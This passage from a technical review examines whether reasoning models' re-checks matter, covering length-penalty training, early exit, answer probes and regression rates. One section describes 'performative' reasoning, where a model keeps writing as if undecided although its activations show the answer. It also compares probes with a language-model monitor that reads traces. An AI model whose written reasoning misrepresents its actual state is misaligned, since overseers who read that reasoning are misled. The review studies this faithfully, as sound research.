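The reward counts steps instead of tokens. The number of steps $k$ is one plus the number of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the attempt, and $\mu$ is the average $k$ among correct attempts in the group. Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the reward is proportional to

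$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\left[1-\beta\tanh\!\left(\frac{k-\mu}{\mu}\right)\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and an average of four steps, a correct attempt with two steps scores 1.23 and one with six scores 0.77. A useful check that opens with "wait" lowers the score as much as a useless one, and a long calculation without a "wait" doesn't lower it at all.

On Qwen3-8B, Step-GRPO shortened outputs by 32% and raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 79.9% to 82.1%, compared with 80.9% for plain GRPO. Part of the difference comes from AIME 2025, where Step-GRPO answered 22 of 30 questions correctly and GRPO answered 20, apparently in a single run. The two methods scored almost the same on the 4-billion-parameter model, and plain GRPO scored 2.9 points higher on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

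Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on correct traces that DEER had shortened. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 72.6%, and its outputs on GPQA-Diamond became longer.

### Penalising reflection itself

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, put a price on reflection words as well as on length. Their method, ARLCP, gives an attempt the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\big(1-\alpha_1 f(\text{reflection words})-\alpha_2 f(\text{tokens})\big)$$

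The function $f$ compares the attempt with the correct ones in its group and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 0.2, so every correct attempt receives a reward of at least 0.8. The reflection weight $\alpha_1$ is 0.05 for up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 above 80. Yu and colleagues say this leaves room for extensive reasoning on complex problems, but the formula does the opposite for reflection, because the penalty is heaviest for the attempts that reflect most.

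On R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ARLCP cut tokens by 53.1% and raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.8 points. The reflection penalty alone cut tokens by 29.6% and raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while a length penalty alone cut tokens by 58.1% and raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. This suggests that cutting reflection words is better for accuracy than cutting text in general, although the length-only version also cut far more text.

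The 5.8 points are a poor measure of how much harm reflection had been doing. Yu and colleagues did not train a version without any penalty, and training without one can also raise accuracy. When Tan, Gao and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with plain GRPO, it gained between 2.2 and 4.4 points on each of four benchmarks. The tests of ARLCP also allowed only 16,000 tokens, and the untrained model averaged more than 12,000 on AIME, so some of its traces were probably cut off at the limit.

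DEPO targets text after the answer most directly. A second language model finds the sentence in a correct attempt that first reaches the correct answer. The program counts the re-checks and changes of approach after that point, $K$, and multiplies the push on all the later text in the trace by

$$f = 1-\beta\,(1-e^{-\beta K})$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, four re-checks reduce the training signal on that text to 57% of its normal size, and adding more can never reduce it below 50%. Training therefore still reinforces these checks, though less than the solution. But like outcome efficiency, the method relies on an answer key and counts every check after a correct answer as inefficient.

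### Stepwise penalisation and the right control

The clearest case for studying what a penalty does is SWAP, the method that Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published in March 2026. It tries to charge for length only where a trace makes no progress:

1. The program cuts the trace into steps of about 350 tokens.
2. After each step $k$, it measures $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer.
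3. The step earns a reward $\Delta_k$ equal to the amount by which $\ell_k$ exceeds its highest earlier value, or zero if it doesn't.
4. If a correct attempt is longer than the median correct attempt in its group, the program calculates a total penalty $P$, equal to the excess as a fraction of the median.
5. It divides $P$ among the steps, with weights $w_k \propto \exp(-(\ell_k-\ell_{k-1})/\tau)$, so that steps with little gain pay most.

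The final reward for a step is $\Delta_k - P\,w_k$. For example, a trace might have three steps, a solution and two re-checks, and be 50% longer than the median. The log-probability of the answer rises from −2.0 to −0.1 during the solution and stays there. With $\tau = 1$, the solution gets +1.87 and each re-check, which only confirms the answer, gets −0.23. If the solution had ended in a wrong answer and the first re-check had corrected it, that re-check would have received most of the gain.

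Li and colleagues trained several versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The averages in the table cover six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 / 2025 (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 26.7 / 23.3 | 9,988 |
| Answer and step rewards, no penalty | 45.7 | 32.5 / 24.4 | 6,613 |
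| The same, with the penalty spread evenly over steps | 46.3 | 32.9 / 25.4 | 5,499 |
| The same, with the adaptive penalty | 46.5 | 34.0 / 23.3 | 4,367 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty per step | 42.7 | 25.2 / 20.6 | 2,930 |

The adaptive penalty alone cut token use by 34% and raised accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with a version that had the same training without the penalty. The penalised model used 56% fewer tokens than the base model and scored 4.2 points higher, but the rest of that gain came from 623 steps of training on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and for progress.

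Whether a method appears to reduce accuracy can depend on the control. Compared with the base model, the fixed-penalty version uses 71% fewer tokens and is slightly more accurate. Compared with the unpenalised version, it scores 3.0 points lower on average, 7.3 lower on AIME 2024 and 3.8 lower on AIME 2025. Average length on AIME 2024 fell from 8,027 tokens to 3,264, which was evidently too short for many of the solutions. The fixed penalty did not reduce accuracy on GPQA.

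Training put some pressure on even the unpenalised version to be brief, because it cut off every attempt at 12,000 tokens. The base model averaged more than that on both AIME exams. Attempts that hit the limit could not earn the reward for a correct answer, which probably explains part of the drop from 9,988 to 6,613 tokens. A control with a much higher limit might have produced longer traces and, on hard problems, higher accuracy.

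The result holds on a larger model. After plain GRPO, Qwen3-14B scored 77.4% on five benchmarks using 6,975 tokens. With SWAP, it scored 77.6% using 4,324 tokens, 38% fewer.

### Harder and less familiar questions

When a penalty lowers accuracy, the loss tends to appear on the hardest questions. In tests by Tan, Gao and colleagues, DEPO beat plain GRPO on MATH-500 with both models, but trailed it by 2.3 to 2.8 points on each AIME exam. They ran each AIME question 16 times and allowed 16,000 tokens, a limit that should have favoured the shorter traces. Hou and colleagues' QwQ-32B lost 1.3 points on MATH-500 and 6.3 on AIME 2024. They found that its AIME traces could shrink from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but shortening them further made accuracy fall sharply.

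Li and colleagues also tested 7-billion-parameter versions of L1. L1-Max scored 44.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.3% for the original model, while its score on GPQA was unchanged.

The methods trained models on mathematics, so questions from other subjects test whether the shorter style transfers. ARLCP shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MMLU by 41%, and accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.1%. At similar response lengths, L1 was roughly as accurate as its unpenalised control on GPQA and on questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test.

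Step-GRPO gives a more worrying result on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3-8B's score fell from 62.1% to 56.1%. The control run with plain GRPO scored even lower, at 54.6%. The loss therefore seems to come from training on mathematics, rather than from checks that the model dropped under pressure to take fewer steps.

These tests use exam questions and programming problems whose answers software can mark, so they are weak evidence about tasks such as research or legal analysis, where errors are harder to notice.

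### How much checking survives

Several teams counted checks before and after training and found fewer afterward, though some remained. *Leash* (2025) describes a penalty that adapts during training. With this penalty, expressions such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" fell from 9.38 to 3.69, while average length fell from 16,900 to 6,200 tokens. Both dropped by about 60%, so the amount of checking per token stayed roughly the same.

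Hou and colleagues found that checking fell slightly more than other text. On MATH-500, hesitation words became much rarer per 1,000 tokens, verification words became slightly rarer, and calculation words became slightly more common. The responses were also less than half as long, so the number of verification words per response fell by more than half. In one of their examples, the trace went from repeated checks to a single check.

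Aggarwal and Welleck compared the same model at different target lengths. Verification words made up about twice as large a share of 4,096-token outputs as of 512-token ones, so an output eight times as long contained about sixteen times as many. This suggests that the model drops checks before the solution when it has to write less.

Tan, Gao and colleagues counted the re-checks that came after the correct answer, and DEPO produced about half as many as plain GRPO. On MATH-500, adding the reduced push to a length penalty lowered the count from 3.1 to 1.6 per response, while accuracy went from 93.8% to 94.4%. This is the best evidence here that training can remove confirmatory checks without lowering accuracy, at least on problems the model nearly always gets right.

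Whether such counts mean that needless checks disappeared depends on how "needless" is defined. Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the steps of 200 traces into forward reasoning, verification and redundancy. Their instructions defined verification, including double-checking and recalculating, as valid and useful, and limited redundancy to repetition, loops and stalled thinking. By this standard, 22.9% of Step-GRPO's steps were verification and 10.9% were redundant, the lowest redundant share of any model they compared.

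The detour through 25 in the rolls example would count as useful verification under these instructions but as inefficient text under DEPO's rule. Step-GRPO's training did not use these labels and counted every "wait" the same way. The labels describe the text that remained after training, and verification can make up a healthy share of that text even if the number of checks has fallen, because the whole trace is shorter.

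Checks that involve more than rereading can also become less frequent during training. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a programming agent trained with GRPO ran tests on its code an average of 2.87 times per attempt early in the first pass through the data, but only 1.58 times early in the second. A similar drop occurred in another version that had reminders and tools for checking. Each version was trained only once, and the paper does not establish the cause.

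### Better first answers or fewer idle checks

Unlike an early exit, training can change the first answer as well as the checks that follow it. Suppose a model's first answer is correct on 80% of questions and its later checks raise accuracy to 85%. After training with a penalty, the first answer is correct on 84%, the model checks much less, and final accuracy is still 85%. Getting the same accuracy with shorter traces doesn't show that the original checks were needless, since they raised accuracy by five points before training. The trained model needs fewer checks because its first answer is wrong less often.

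An unpenalised control removes only part of this problem. Both versions get the practice that improves first answers, but the penalty may itself lead the model to solve problems more directly, or to check intermediate steps before it states an answer. The comparisons above rely on final accuracy, so they can't separate these effects. To do that, researchers would need to measure first-answer accuracy in both versions, as Kang and colleagues did for models that had finished training.

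Li and colleagues come closer to an answer by testing individual steps. They deleted one late step from each of 570 correct traces and had the model continue from there. Deleting a step with a high $\Delta_k$ lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 5.5 for a random step. Deleting a step with a low $\Delta_k$, a group that would include most confirmations, lowered accuracy by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.0).

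Those steps therefore made almost no difference on average, but "low gain" also covers failed attempts and restatements, and the model could redo a deleted check when it continued. The low-gain steps also helped more when the model was struggling. Including one raised success by 14 percentage points where the model succeeded less than 25% of the time, but did not raise it where the model already succeeded 50 to 75% of the time. Some of the 14-point increase may be chance, because each success rate came from only 16 continuations and unusually low estimates tend to rise when measured again.

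## Is the answer already settled inside the model before the checks begin?

The evidence so far comes from changing what a model writes and measuring the effect on its accuracy. Three studies from 2026 instead left the trace unchanged and tracked how the answer developed, by forcing an answer after every sentence or by reading the model's internal activations. They found that the answer often stops changing long before the trace ends. But an answer that stays the same for the rest of one trace was not necessarily settled when it first appeared.

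### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Early-exit programs use forced answers to decide when to stop. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used them to map finished traces. They split each trace into sentences and had the model answer from the first sentence alone, then from the first two, and so on. This gives an *answer trajectory* $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning. The last switch comes right after sentence

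$$t^* = \max\{i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\}$$

If the trajectory for the question about the baker's rolls is 380, 380, 408, 408, 408, the last switch happens at the sentence that first states 408, before both checks.

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages combine four very different tasks. The table gives raw figures before the slash and figures from smoothed trajectories after it. Smoothing ignores answer changes that last only a sentence or two.

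| Task | Traces in which the answer never changed (%) | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | 58.6 / 67.0 | 555 / 867 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4 / 23.5 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 / 63.0 | 148 / 107 |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 97.7 / 98.8 | 647 / 856 |

The headline figures appear to be averages of the smoothed values. On mathematics, the source of most of the evidence about checking, the answer changed in about four of five traces. Tool choice lowers the average because the model almost always picked the same tool with or without reasoning. The token counts seem to include only traces with at least one switch. The 856-token figure for tool choice therefore comes from about a dozen of 1,000 traces, yet it has a quarter of the weight in the 760-token average.

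Datta and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations after each sentence and predicts whether the current answer is final. They report that stopping on its signal saves about 500 tokens per query with a 2% drop in accuracy. Their results for Qwen3-4B support this, but accuracy falls quickly as the savings grow. On the numeric problems, a probe trained on all four tasks saved 502 tokens with a loss of 1.3 points, 861 tokens with a loss of 7.7 points, and 1,048 tokens with a loss of 19.2 points. The losses are multiples of 1.28 points, which suggests that the test set had 78 questions and that the smallest loss was a single question.

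The model may not have worked out the answer it is forced to give. With four options, a random guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time. Lucky matches are also possible on the numeric problems, because their answers were limited to one token, which for Qwen3 means a single digit.

A stable answer may also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy was only 5.2%, yet the forced answer never changed in 39% of traces. On most of those questions, the model evidently started with a wrong answer and kept it. The later text didn't change the answer, but a better check would have been valuable.

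### Reading the answer from activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally for each token. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict from these numbers which of four options a model would finally choose. Probes that read a single token's activations performed close to chance, so the researchers used *attention probes*, which combine all the tokens so far. Leaving out some details, a probe gives token $j$, with activations $h_j$, the weight

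$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

and computes the probabilities of the four options from the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_j h_j$. Training sets the vector $q$, so the probe learns which tokens carry information about the answer.

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with forced answering and with a *monitor*, another language model that reads the trace and identifies which answer, if any, the text has reached. They tested DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, which are much larger than most of the models in the early-exit studies.

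On a corrected version of MMLU, both the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, while the monitor did so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy over the trace differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers call reasoning *performative* when the model continues as if undecided although a confident answer can already be read from its activations.

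In one example, the question is what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence was above 90% before the reasoning began, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On questions like this, the answer is available before the model writes any solution, so the finding applies to the whole trace and not specifically to the checks.

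Boppana and colleagues also used the probe for early exit, taking its prediction as the answer. For DeepSeek-R1, exiting at 95% confidence on MMLU kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, exiting at 80% confidence also kept 97% and saved 50%.

In another example, the question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the model's reasoning took the difference between the versions into account, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Exiting at 90% confidence would therefore have kept the wrong answer.

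### What a probe may be reading

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about an answer, but not that the model has decided on that answer or even uses the information. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes the name of a candidate, its activations must help produce that name, so a probe could be detecting the upcoming word rather than a decision.

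One test of this used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and examined Qwen3.5-4B's activations at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the upcoming candidate with 97% accuracy. Another, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was 22% accurate, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

The result was different for Qwen3-8B on MMLU. The probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option the model would mention, and could do so before the model had written any option letter. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe predicted that wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it was tracking the model's choice. This supports Boppana and colleagues' reading of their MMLU results. Han and colleagues changed the task, the model and the type of probe together, so they can't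 say why the two results differ.

Probes that predict whether an attempt will *succeed* have a related problem. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), much of what they detect is the question's difficulty, and little is specific to the attempt.

### Does "wait" reflect real doubt?

Often writing "wait" while its activations showed no doubt would suggest that many of a model's re-checks are only a habit of style. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered something or had a sudden realisation. They compared 215 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with the other 307. The marked steps made up 2.0% of the confident traces and 4.5% of the others.

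They conclude that these moments usually reflect genuine uncertainty, and they write in their summary that the moments occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. "Almost exclusively" is too strong. The rate is less than half as high when the probe indicates no uncertainty, but that is still one such step in every fifty. Difficulty could also explain both the lower confidence and the extra reconsideration.

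The results on the timing of reconsiderations were mixed. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for gpt-oss-120b the reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results also depended heavily on the window size.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence that settles an answer. Like Datta and colleagues, they force an answer after every sentence. They then measure $p_i$, the probability that the model gives after sentence $i$ to the first token of the answer it ends on. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase:

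$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The table applies this to two versions of the rolls trace, with invented probabilities. In the second version, the model first writes 398 and corrects it only through the detour through 25.

| Trace up to the end of | $p$ if the first answer is 408 | $p$ if the first answer is 398 |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The first candidate answer | 0.97 (**boundary**) | 0.02 |
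| The recomputation | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| The detour through 25 | 0.99 | 0.95 (**boundary**) |

One sentence usually stood out in the studied traces. On MATH-500 with gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary fell after 43 to 68% of the trace for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark, but after only 13 to 23% for Gemma 4 26B.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about equally often before and after the boundary, so readers can't use these words to tell whether the answer is still changing.

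The model's answer often changed before the boundary. In about 41% of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, the model was at some point confident in a different answer from its final one. These were forced answers, which the model may never have written down, but they show that a single confident answer is weak evidence that the model has settled on it.

### Stopping at the boundary

Finding the boundary requires the finished trace, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to recognise it during generation. A probe labels each sentence as having no confident answer yet, a temporary answer or the final answer. The program stops the reasoning after a set number of consecutive "final" labels.

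The probe for gpt-oss-20b was trained on MATH-500 traces. On held-out problems from the same benchmark, exiting at the first "final" label saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full traces' accuracy, a drop of about nine points from 80%. Waiting for five "final" labels in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

The probe saved 25% of the tokens on AIME 2025 and 35% on GPQA-Diamond, and accuracy fell less on both than on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and exiting early saved only 6% of the tokens. The small saving suggests that most traces ran nearly to the end, while a minority stopped before the model had solved the puzzle. The model typically reached two or three confident wrong answers before solving a ZebraLogic puzzle, which may have misled a probe trained on mathematics.

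### Altering numbers before and after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues also tested the boundary by corrupting gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. They shifted a random share of the numbers up or down by 1 to 5, then forced the model to answer and compared its answer with the original.

| Condition | Text available to the model | Same answer with 20% of numbers altered | Same answer with 50% altered |
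|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boundary | Altered text up to the boundary, nothing after it | 61% | 27% |
| After the boundary | Intact text up to the boundary, altered text after it | 95% | 72% |

The researchers take the difference as evidence that the later text has little or no influence. But altering half the numbers in that text changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though the intact solution was still there, so the model does use the later text when it answers.

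This is compatible with the finding that *removing* the later text leaves the answer unchanged. If someone deletes the detour through 25 from the rolls trace, the model still has 408 from the first line. Changing the detour so that it ends at 411 gives the model two conflicting results, and it may choose the wrong one. A useful check that finds an error also introduces a conflicting result. The test doesn't measure how often that happens in normal traces.

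The two conditions are also poorly matched. When the early text is altered, the model gets no later text, so it can't use an intact re-check to recover. When the later text is altered, the model still has an intact solution. A fairer comparison would alter the early text and leave the later text in place. If the model then kept its answer more often, the re-checks would be protecting it against errors in the solution.

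Some of the damage may also come from changing the stated answer rather than the reasoning. If the text up to the boundary states the answer once, altering 20% of the numbers changes that statement about one time in five. This could explain up to half of the 39% of runs in which the answer changed. In the other condition, the original statement always stays intact, and the later text may repeat it several times.

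Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that a stated answer can matter more than the reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered GSM8K problems correctly 99% of the time after reading solutions with corrupted reasoning and a correct final line, but only 35% of the time when the reasoning was correct and the final line was wrong. However, the solutions were short, and a 32-billion-parameter model almost never followed the wrong line. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) also found that removing explicit answer statements preserved most of the benefit of supplied reasoning. Copying is therefore probably only part of the explanation for gpt-oss-20b.

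### Settled only in hindsight

The model makes the same detour in both rolls traces above. The detour counts as epiphenomenal when the first answer is right, because it comes after the boundary, but it becomes the boundary when it corrects a wrong first answer. The method defines the boundary by the final answer, so a check that produces that answer will normally fall at or before the boundary. The same is true of the last switch in a forced-answer trajectory.

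The definition therefore explains why the text after the boundary rarely corrects anything. It doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence will hold steady. But Scalena and colleagues report that in these traces, confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its initial and final levels, even temporarily, during the later checks.

But a single trace shows only one way the model could have continued. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the probability that an answer forced now would be correct from the probability that the final answer will be correct. Suppose the model has just written 398, and 70% of possible continuations would include a check that finds the mistake. An answer forced now would almost certainly be wrong, but the final answer would have about a 70% chance of being correct. Forced answering would make the answer look settled, even though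 it will probably change. To estimate the final answer's chance of being correct, researchers would have to sample many continuations from the same point.

The choice of traces limits the conclusions further. Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that the model could answer correctly without a trace, and kept only traces that raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Taken literally, the second rule also excludes traces in which a later check turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They also removed traces whose final answer began with the same token as a different intermediate answer, which excluded 57% of Gemma's traces on AIME. Their corruption test covers only one model and one benchmark.

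None of the three studies measures how often the answer had already settled when the model first wrote a candidate answer. Boppana and colleagues come closest with their monitor, but only on multiple-choice questions, where a model can often guess from the options. On mathematics, the boundary may be the sentence that states the answer, or it could come after a first check, in which case the study provides no evidence against that check.

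### Does difficulty or the model matter more?

Boppana and colleagues attribute performative reasoning mainly to easy questions. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the question, since the boundary came much earlier in Gemma's traces than in gpt-oss-20b's on every benchmark.

The two studies measure different things. Boppana and colleagues compare what a probe can read with what the text reveals. The boundary's position also depends on how much the model writes afterwards. If two models both reach an answer after 500 tokens, but one stops at 1,000 and the other at 2,500, the boundary falls at 50% of the first trace and 20% of the second. Scalena and colleagues also filtered out the easiest questions, where the effect of difficulty should be strongest.

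Each study also contains some evidence for the other view. On the same GPQA-Diamond questions, Boppana and colleagues' measure of performative reasoning was 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 but 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's traces were more than twice as long when they included a confident intermediate answer, a pattern they connect with harder problems. Difficulty also depends on the model. In Boppana and colleagues' MMLU tests, the probe could decode the final answer much earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in its 1.5-billion-parameter version.

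Datta and colleagues' results suggest that the two views can be reconciled, because whether reasoning changes the answer seems to depend strongly on the task. Across five models, one of them run at two effort settings, the forced answer never changed in 50 to 68% of multiple-choice traces, but in only 8 to 31% of numeric ones. Having only four options also makes early matches more likely, however. How long a model continues after its forced answer last changes depends more on the model and its settings. On the numeric problems, gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 307 tokens after that point at medium effort and 824 at high effort.

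## How often does further reasoning repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one?

When a model changes its answer after the first candidate, the change can be a *repair*, from wrong to right, or a *regression*, from right to wrong. An accuracy score shows only the difference between the two. Let $a$ be first-answer accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong first answers that end up right, and $s$ the share of right first answers that end up wrong. Final accuracy is $a(1-s) + (1-a)r$, so the text after the first answer changes accuracy by

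$$\text{net gain} = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

Suppose 85% of answers are right at first ($a = 0.85$), and further reasoning repairs 30% of the wrong ones ($r = 0.30$) and spoils 1% of the right ones ($s = 0.01$). It then repairs 4.5% of all answers and spoils 0.85%, so accuracy rises by 3.65 percentage points. With $r = 0.68$ and $s = 0.12$, it repairs 10.2% of all answers and spoils the same share, so accuracy stays at 85% even though about a fifth of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

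Further reasoning raises accuracy only if $r/s$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $r$ is the fraction of wrong first answers it repairs, $s$ is the fraction of right first answers it spoils, and $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers. A small $s$ therefore matters more when the first answers are more accurate. The threshold is 1 when half the first answers are right, 5.7 when 85% are, and 19 when 95% are.

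The change in accuracy between a model's first and final answers reflects both the wrong answers it repaired and the right ones it spoiled, so it can't determine either rate exactly, though it sometimes narrows both considerably. In Kang and colleagues' uncut traces, Qwen3-8B went from 92.2% at the first answer to 97.4% at the end on MATH-500. Since only 2.6% of the final answers were wrong, the model spoiled no more than 2.8% of its right first answers and repaired at least two-thirds of the wrong ones. On AIME 2024, it went from 81.7% to 82.1%, which could mean that it repaired 2% of its wrong answers and spoiled none, or that it repaired 30% and spoiled about 6% of the right ones. Kang and colleagues classed a small share of reflections as corrective, but this doesn't show which is more likely because they counted passages, not questions.

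*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gives a reason to expect a low $r$ on hard problems. It treats the text before the first "alternatively" as the first reasoning step, and finds that when this step leads to a wrong answer, the final answer is usually wrong too. Wrong first steps are also more common on questions the model can't solve at all, so some of these failures are weak evidence of how well the model corrects itself.

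### Counting regressions with forced answers

The largest reported regression rates come from Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They split each finished trace at its line breaks and force the model to answer before the first line and after every line. They count any reasoning after the first correct answer as overthinking, which is *verbose* if the final answer is still right and *harmful* if it is wrong. The harmful rate is the share of all questions that show harmful overthinking.

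Most of their tests used vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Across five such models, the harmful rate was 4 to 8% on AI2D, a set of science diagrams, and 7 to 14% on MathVista, which covers mathematics with pictures. They also tested two models on text alone:

| Model and benchmark | No trace (%) | Full trace (%) | Stopped at first correct forced answer (%) | Harmful rate (%) |
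|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

The last column is the difference between the two before it, by construction. Taken at face value, it means that on four-fifths of the AIME questions Qwen3 got wrong, it had the right answer and lost it. (The AIME percentages are all multiples of a twelfth for Qwen3 and of an eighteenth for InternS1, so they may rest on very few questions.)

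Some of these regressions are clearly real. In one example, a vision model correctly counts six missing bricks in a picture, then wrongly adds that two bricks are missing on the right side and ends with an answer of five. In another, it has an angle of 65° and then changes it to 61° through an arithmetic error. Caldarella and colleagues had a second model sort 4,842 harmful traces by the error that came after the last correct forced answer. Most were errors in logic or misreadings of the image, and calculation errors were never the largest group.

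But the only categories were visual, calculation and logical errors, so a trace whose early answer was right by luck also had to be classed as one of these.

Caldarella and colleagues also argue that shorter traces don't solve the problem. When they stopped each trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. These figures are hard to reconcile. The harmful rate counts traces that end wrong after having been right, so adding it to accuracy should give the share of traces that reached a correct answer at any point. The sum is 82.7% for the shortened traces but only 76.6% for the full ones, and cutting a trace short can't add a correct answer to it. The averages may cover different questions, or the two rates may have different denominators. Either way, the figures are poor evidence that early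 stopping does this kind of harm.

### Why oracle stopping overstates the harm

Stopping at the first correct forced answer is a form of oracle stopping. Like the oracle in the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, it counts lucky answers as successes.

Suppose a model can only guess at a four-option question whose correct answer is D. When forced to answer at successive points in its trace, it gives B, B, D, C and A, and its final answer is A. The oracle stops at D and counts the question as solved. The protocol therefore records harmful overthinking, although the model never worked out D and may never have written it in the trace.

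The more often a program forces an answer, the more likely the oracle score is to count a lucky guess as correct. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, but the chance that at least one guess is right rises to 68% with four independent guesses and 94% with ten. Forced answers from neighbouring lines are far from independent, because most repeat the previous one. But Qwen3's traces averaged 126 lines on GPQA and 373 on AIME, which leaves room for several different guesses. The oracle score is in effect a kind of pass@$k$ with a large $k$, computed on one trace.

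The comparison also includes every regression but no repairs, because the oracle never stops too early. In the table above, full traces score 19 to 33 points higher than answers without a trace, so reasoning turned many wrong forced answers into right ones.

The same bias affects a well-known result in Song, Oh and colleagues' *ThinkBrake* (2025). They inserted the end-of-thinking marker at every sentence boundary in Qwen3-4B-Thinking's traces and picked the best stopping point afterwards.

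| Benchmark | Full trace (%) | Oracle stopping (%) | Thinking tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1 | 97.8 | 69% |
| MATH-500 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.1 | 86.7 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.2 | 93.3 | 46% |
| Average | 86.0 | 94.4 | 54% |

The error rate falls from 14.0% to 5.6%, with 54% fewer thinking tokens. Song and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion of the failures come from overthinking rather than inability. However, an AIME trace from this model runs to about 20,000 tokens, and each of its many sentence boundaries gives the model another attempt. The 17-point gain on AIME 2025 is an upper limit on what perfect stopping could recover, and much of it may be luck.

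Their practical method, also called ThinkBrake, shows how much of the gain is available without an answer key. At the end of each sentence, it compares the probability of the most likely next token, $p^*$, with that of the end-of-thinking marker, $p_{\text{end}}$, and stops the trace if

$$\log \frac{p^*}{p_{\text{end}}} \le \tau$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the trace stops once the best continuation is at most about 1.1 times as likely as stopping. On the same model, this setting raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 95.3% to 96.6%, but lowered it by 9.9 points on AIME 2024 and 13.4 points on AIME 2025, while saving a third of the tokens on AIME. Larger Qwen3 models mostly kept their accuracy but saved less.

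Song and colleagues attribute the AIME losses to faulty reasoning after the model had solved the problem. They looked at 16 problems that the oracle got right and ThinkBrake got wrong, and found that ThinkBrake had stopped before the oracle in only two. But the oracle may have stopped when the model's answer was right by luck, so ThinkBrake could stop later and still be too early for the model to have settled on a solution. The full traces also did much better than ThinkBrake on these exams, so many questions needed more reasoning.

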